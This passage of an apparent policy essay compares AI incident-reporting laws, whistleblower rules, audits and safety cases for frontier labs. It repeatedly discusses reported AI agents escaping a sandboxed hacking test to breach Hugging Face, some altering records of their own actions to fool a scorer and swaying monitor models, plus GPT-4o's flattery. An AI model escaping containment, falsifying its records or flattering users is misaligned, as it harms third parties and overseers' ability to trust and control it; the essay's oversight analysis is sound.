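| SB 53: safety framework | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a change and the reason for it | Public | Yes, if the company weakens a written promise |
| SB 53: report on a new model | At or before release | Public | Partly, as it summarises risk assessments and outside testers' role |
| SB 53: summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services | Partly |
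| SB 53: incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State office, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Seldom |
| RAISE Act: incident report, from 2027 | 72 hours | New York State | Seldom |
| EU code: model report | Normally by release | EU AI Office | Yes, as it covers the access and resources testers had |
| EU code: serious incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Seldom |

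SB 53 is most useful against shortcuts because it requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. If the framework promises a test and the company skips it, the company has broken the law even if nobody gets hurt. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

A company can avoid this by promising less. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" was weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. Companies do need to update their rules when the technology changes this fast, but if a company leaves its strictest promises out of the document that the law enforces, outsiders again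 have only its word that it will keep them.

Vague promises cause similar trouble. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with high hacking ability. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied this, called the framework's wording ambiguous, and said it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods. The dispute was about missing safety work, and it started within days of the release rather than after an accident. The group could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the promise and the model's risk level.

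The EU's code would give a regulator more of the relevant details. A reviewer who reads in a model report that outside testers had six working days can compare this with the code's 20 business days and ask why they had less time. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than experts' lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

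But the code requires a model report only for models a company puts on the market, and the report goes to officials. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, though it still has to comply with the Act by other means. As of early December 2026, no fines under the Act's rules for general-purpose models and no penalties under SB 53 had become public. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties and an injunction, but no court has ruled on it.

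#### Protection for employees

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of a critical safety incident. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who reported an update at least once a month on what they are doing about it.

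An employee who sees the company skip a test that its framework promises can therefore report the shortcut before any harm occurs. A shortcut that breaks no written promise is harder to report safely, because the employee must reasonably believe it creates a catastrophic danger. The flattery in GPT-4o would probably not have counted as such a danger. The act also doesn't specifically protect employees who talk to outside evaluators or reporters, so it would have given limited help to a researcher unsure what they could tell METR.

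In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act leaves whistleblower protection to the state's existing employment law.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have triggered a report?

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "would not have triggered reporting" under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York, according to Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*. Bailey doesn't explain why, but the wording of SB 53 mostly supports the claim. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

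- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

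The breach injured nobody, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so the first three don't apply. The fourth might, because Wijk and colleagues reported that some agents had altered the record of their own actions. Bailey wrote in July, a month before that report. The exception for tests may not apply, since ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. But the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. It could also dispute that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bailey's claim is therefore probably right, but Bailey stated it with too much certainty.

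The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition. It included cases where a model acted without a user's request, or where important controls failed, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The breach would have fitted that definition much better, but later amendments replaced it with wording close to California's.

Even if the breach had counted, a report would have come too late to help Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20 and told the public a day later, sooner than a 15-day or 72-hour deadline would have required. A duty to report containment failures could have made a difference. On May 26, an internal team saw models on the internet without permission. OpenAI would have had to report this by May 29 under a 72-hour deadline, or by June 10, a month before the breach, under a 15-day one. Either report would have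 put the team's observation on record before the July 5 incident.

If such a rule covered every odd action by every agent, officials would get thousands of trivial reports and might miss the important ones. Cases where models reach the internet from a supposedly closed hacking test are a much narrower category.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told The Indian Express that reporting incidents and containment failures should be mandatory. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a framework for independent oversight and for shutting down dangerous models. A federal law could also weaken existing rules. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic drafted a bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and he was unsure whether it was better than passing nothing.

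### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord in September have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

An audit of internal controls could come closer to exposing shortcuts than any incident report. Financial auditors pick a sample of transactions and check whether the right person approved each one, even when no money is known to be missing. An AI auditor could pick ten alerts or ten promised tests and ask for the records. The auditor might also request the indicators in the previous section, such as exceptions to the company's own rules.

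Whether outside review brings shortcuts to light sooner depends largely on the standards. If they require only that a company have a monitoring policy, a developer could pass while leaving its most dangerous tests unmonitored. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may choose firms before anyone knows what the job involves. The accord carries no legal penalty for a company that ignores a finding.

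### Safety cases

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are written arguments, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The writers start with an overall claim, break it into smaller ones and then give the evidence for each. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, which is meant to complement the company's own safety cases, shows what the smaller claims can look like. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will examine whether:

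- training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming fail to elicit subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use; and
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This structure can reveal missing work before anyone is harmed. If OpenAI claimed that no model had attempted subversion in internal use but had monitored only half of that use, a reviewer could see that the evidence didn't support the claim. Under ordinary reporting, the company could publish the clean results from the monitored half and say nothing about the rest.

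A safety case still depends on someone making the right claims. In April 2025 OpenAI could have written an impressive case for its GPT-4o update without mentioning flattery, and only a reviewer who started from a separate list of risks would have noticed the gap. The public may not see it if the company doesn't publish its cases.

People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the case largely as paperwork, and it missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

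### Objections to more outside scrutiny

#### Cost and scarce expertise

Money is probably the least serious problem. If each of Apollo's six researchers cost $500,000 a year (an invented but generous figure), four months of their work would cost $1 million. The time OpenAI's staff spend answering their questions could well cost more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of a two-week pause in training.

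Finding enough qualified people is harder. In October, METR announced that it would place a team of six inside Anthropic. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news of the week and hoped it would become standard.

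Krell is right about the volume. Anthropic's first scan of its 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to finish. Anthropic used Claude instead, and outside reviewers also have to rely on AI. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the models METR used to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts were "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning.

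But reviewers can find a shortcut without reading everything. Finding out whether a company ran the tests in its plan is a much smaller task than judging whether its models are safe, and six people could do it for a fair sample of the plans. That work also needs fewer machine learning experts, who are the hardest people to hire.

#### Secrecy and security

Companies worry that outsiders will leak their designs or give hackers another way in. METR (2026) disclosed an example of the second problem, in which someone stole an API key, a credential for using a company's models, from a METR researcher. METR noticed unusually heavy use, revoked the researcher's access and alerted the AI company concerned. An outside security firm confirmed that the thief had taken nothing else. METR has since tightened its rules on keeping credentials on personal equipment.

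A stolen key is far less serious than stolen weights or source code, but reviewers with employee-level access could lose more than a key. Companies can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on company computers at company sites. Most evidence of a shortcut is also less sensitive than evidence about how to build a model. Anthropic could plausibly argue that explaining what had accelerated its research would help competitors. It would have a weaker case for withholding details of a skipped test, unless they would show attackers an open weakness.

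#### Compliance on paper

A company can publish every document on time and still do poor safety testing. David Robinson argued in his resignation essay that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and change the companies' culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz agrees that a determined company can get around any rule, but he wants rules, laws and a better culture together.

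This objection is strongest against duties that a company can meet with a summary, and weaker against random checks of original records, because faking a test log takes effort, involves several people and is much harder to excuse than vague wording. Boeing's regulator had plenty of documents, but it relied heavily on Boeing's own employees to check them.

#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them for evaluations, research and engineering. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has close social ties to the company and too few staff, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties, and its criticism of Anthropic's risk reports suggests that they haven't silenced it. But Gyges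 is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement.

Auditors who depend on fees may be under more pressure. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

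Measuring smoke is much easier than judging a safety case, so a similar reform might achieve less in AI. The random rechecks would also be hard to copy while so few people can do them. But assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would require little new expertise, and six companies that are about to hire auditors could agree to do both.
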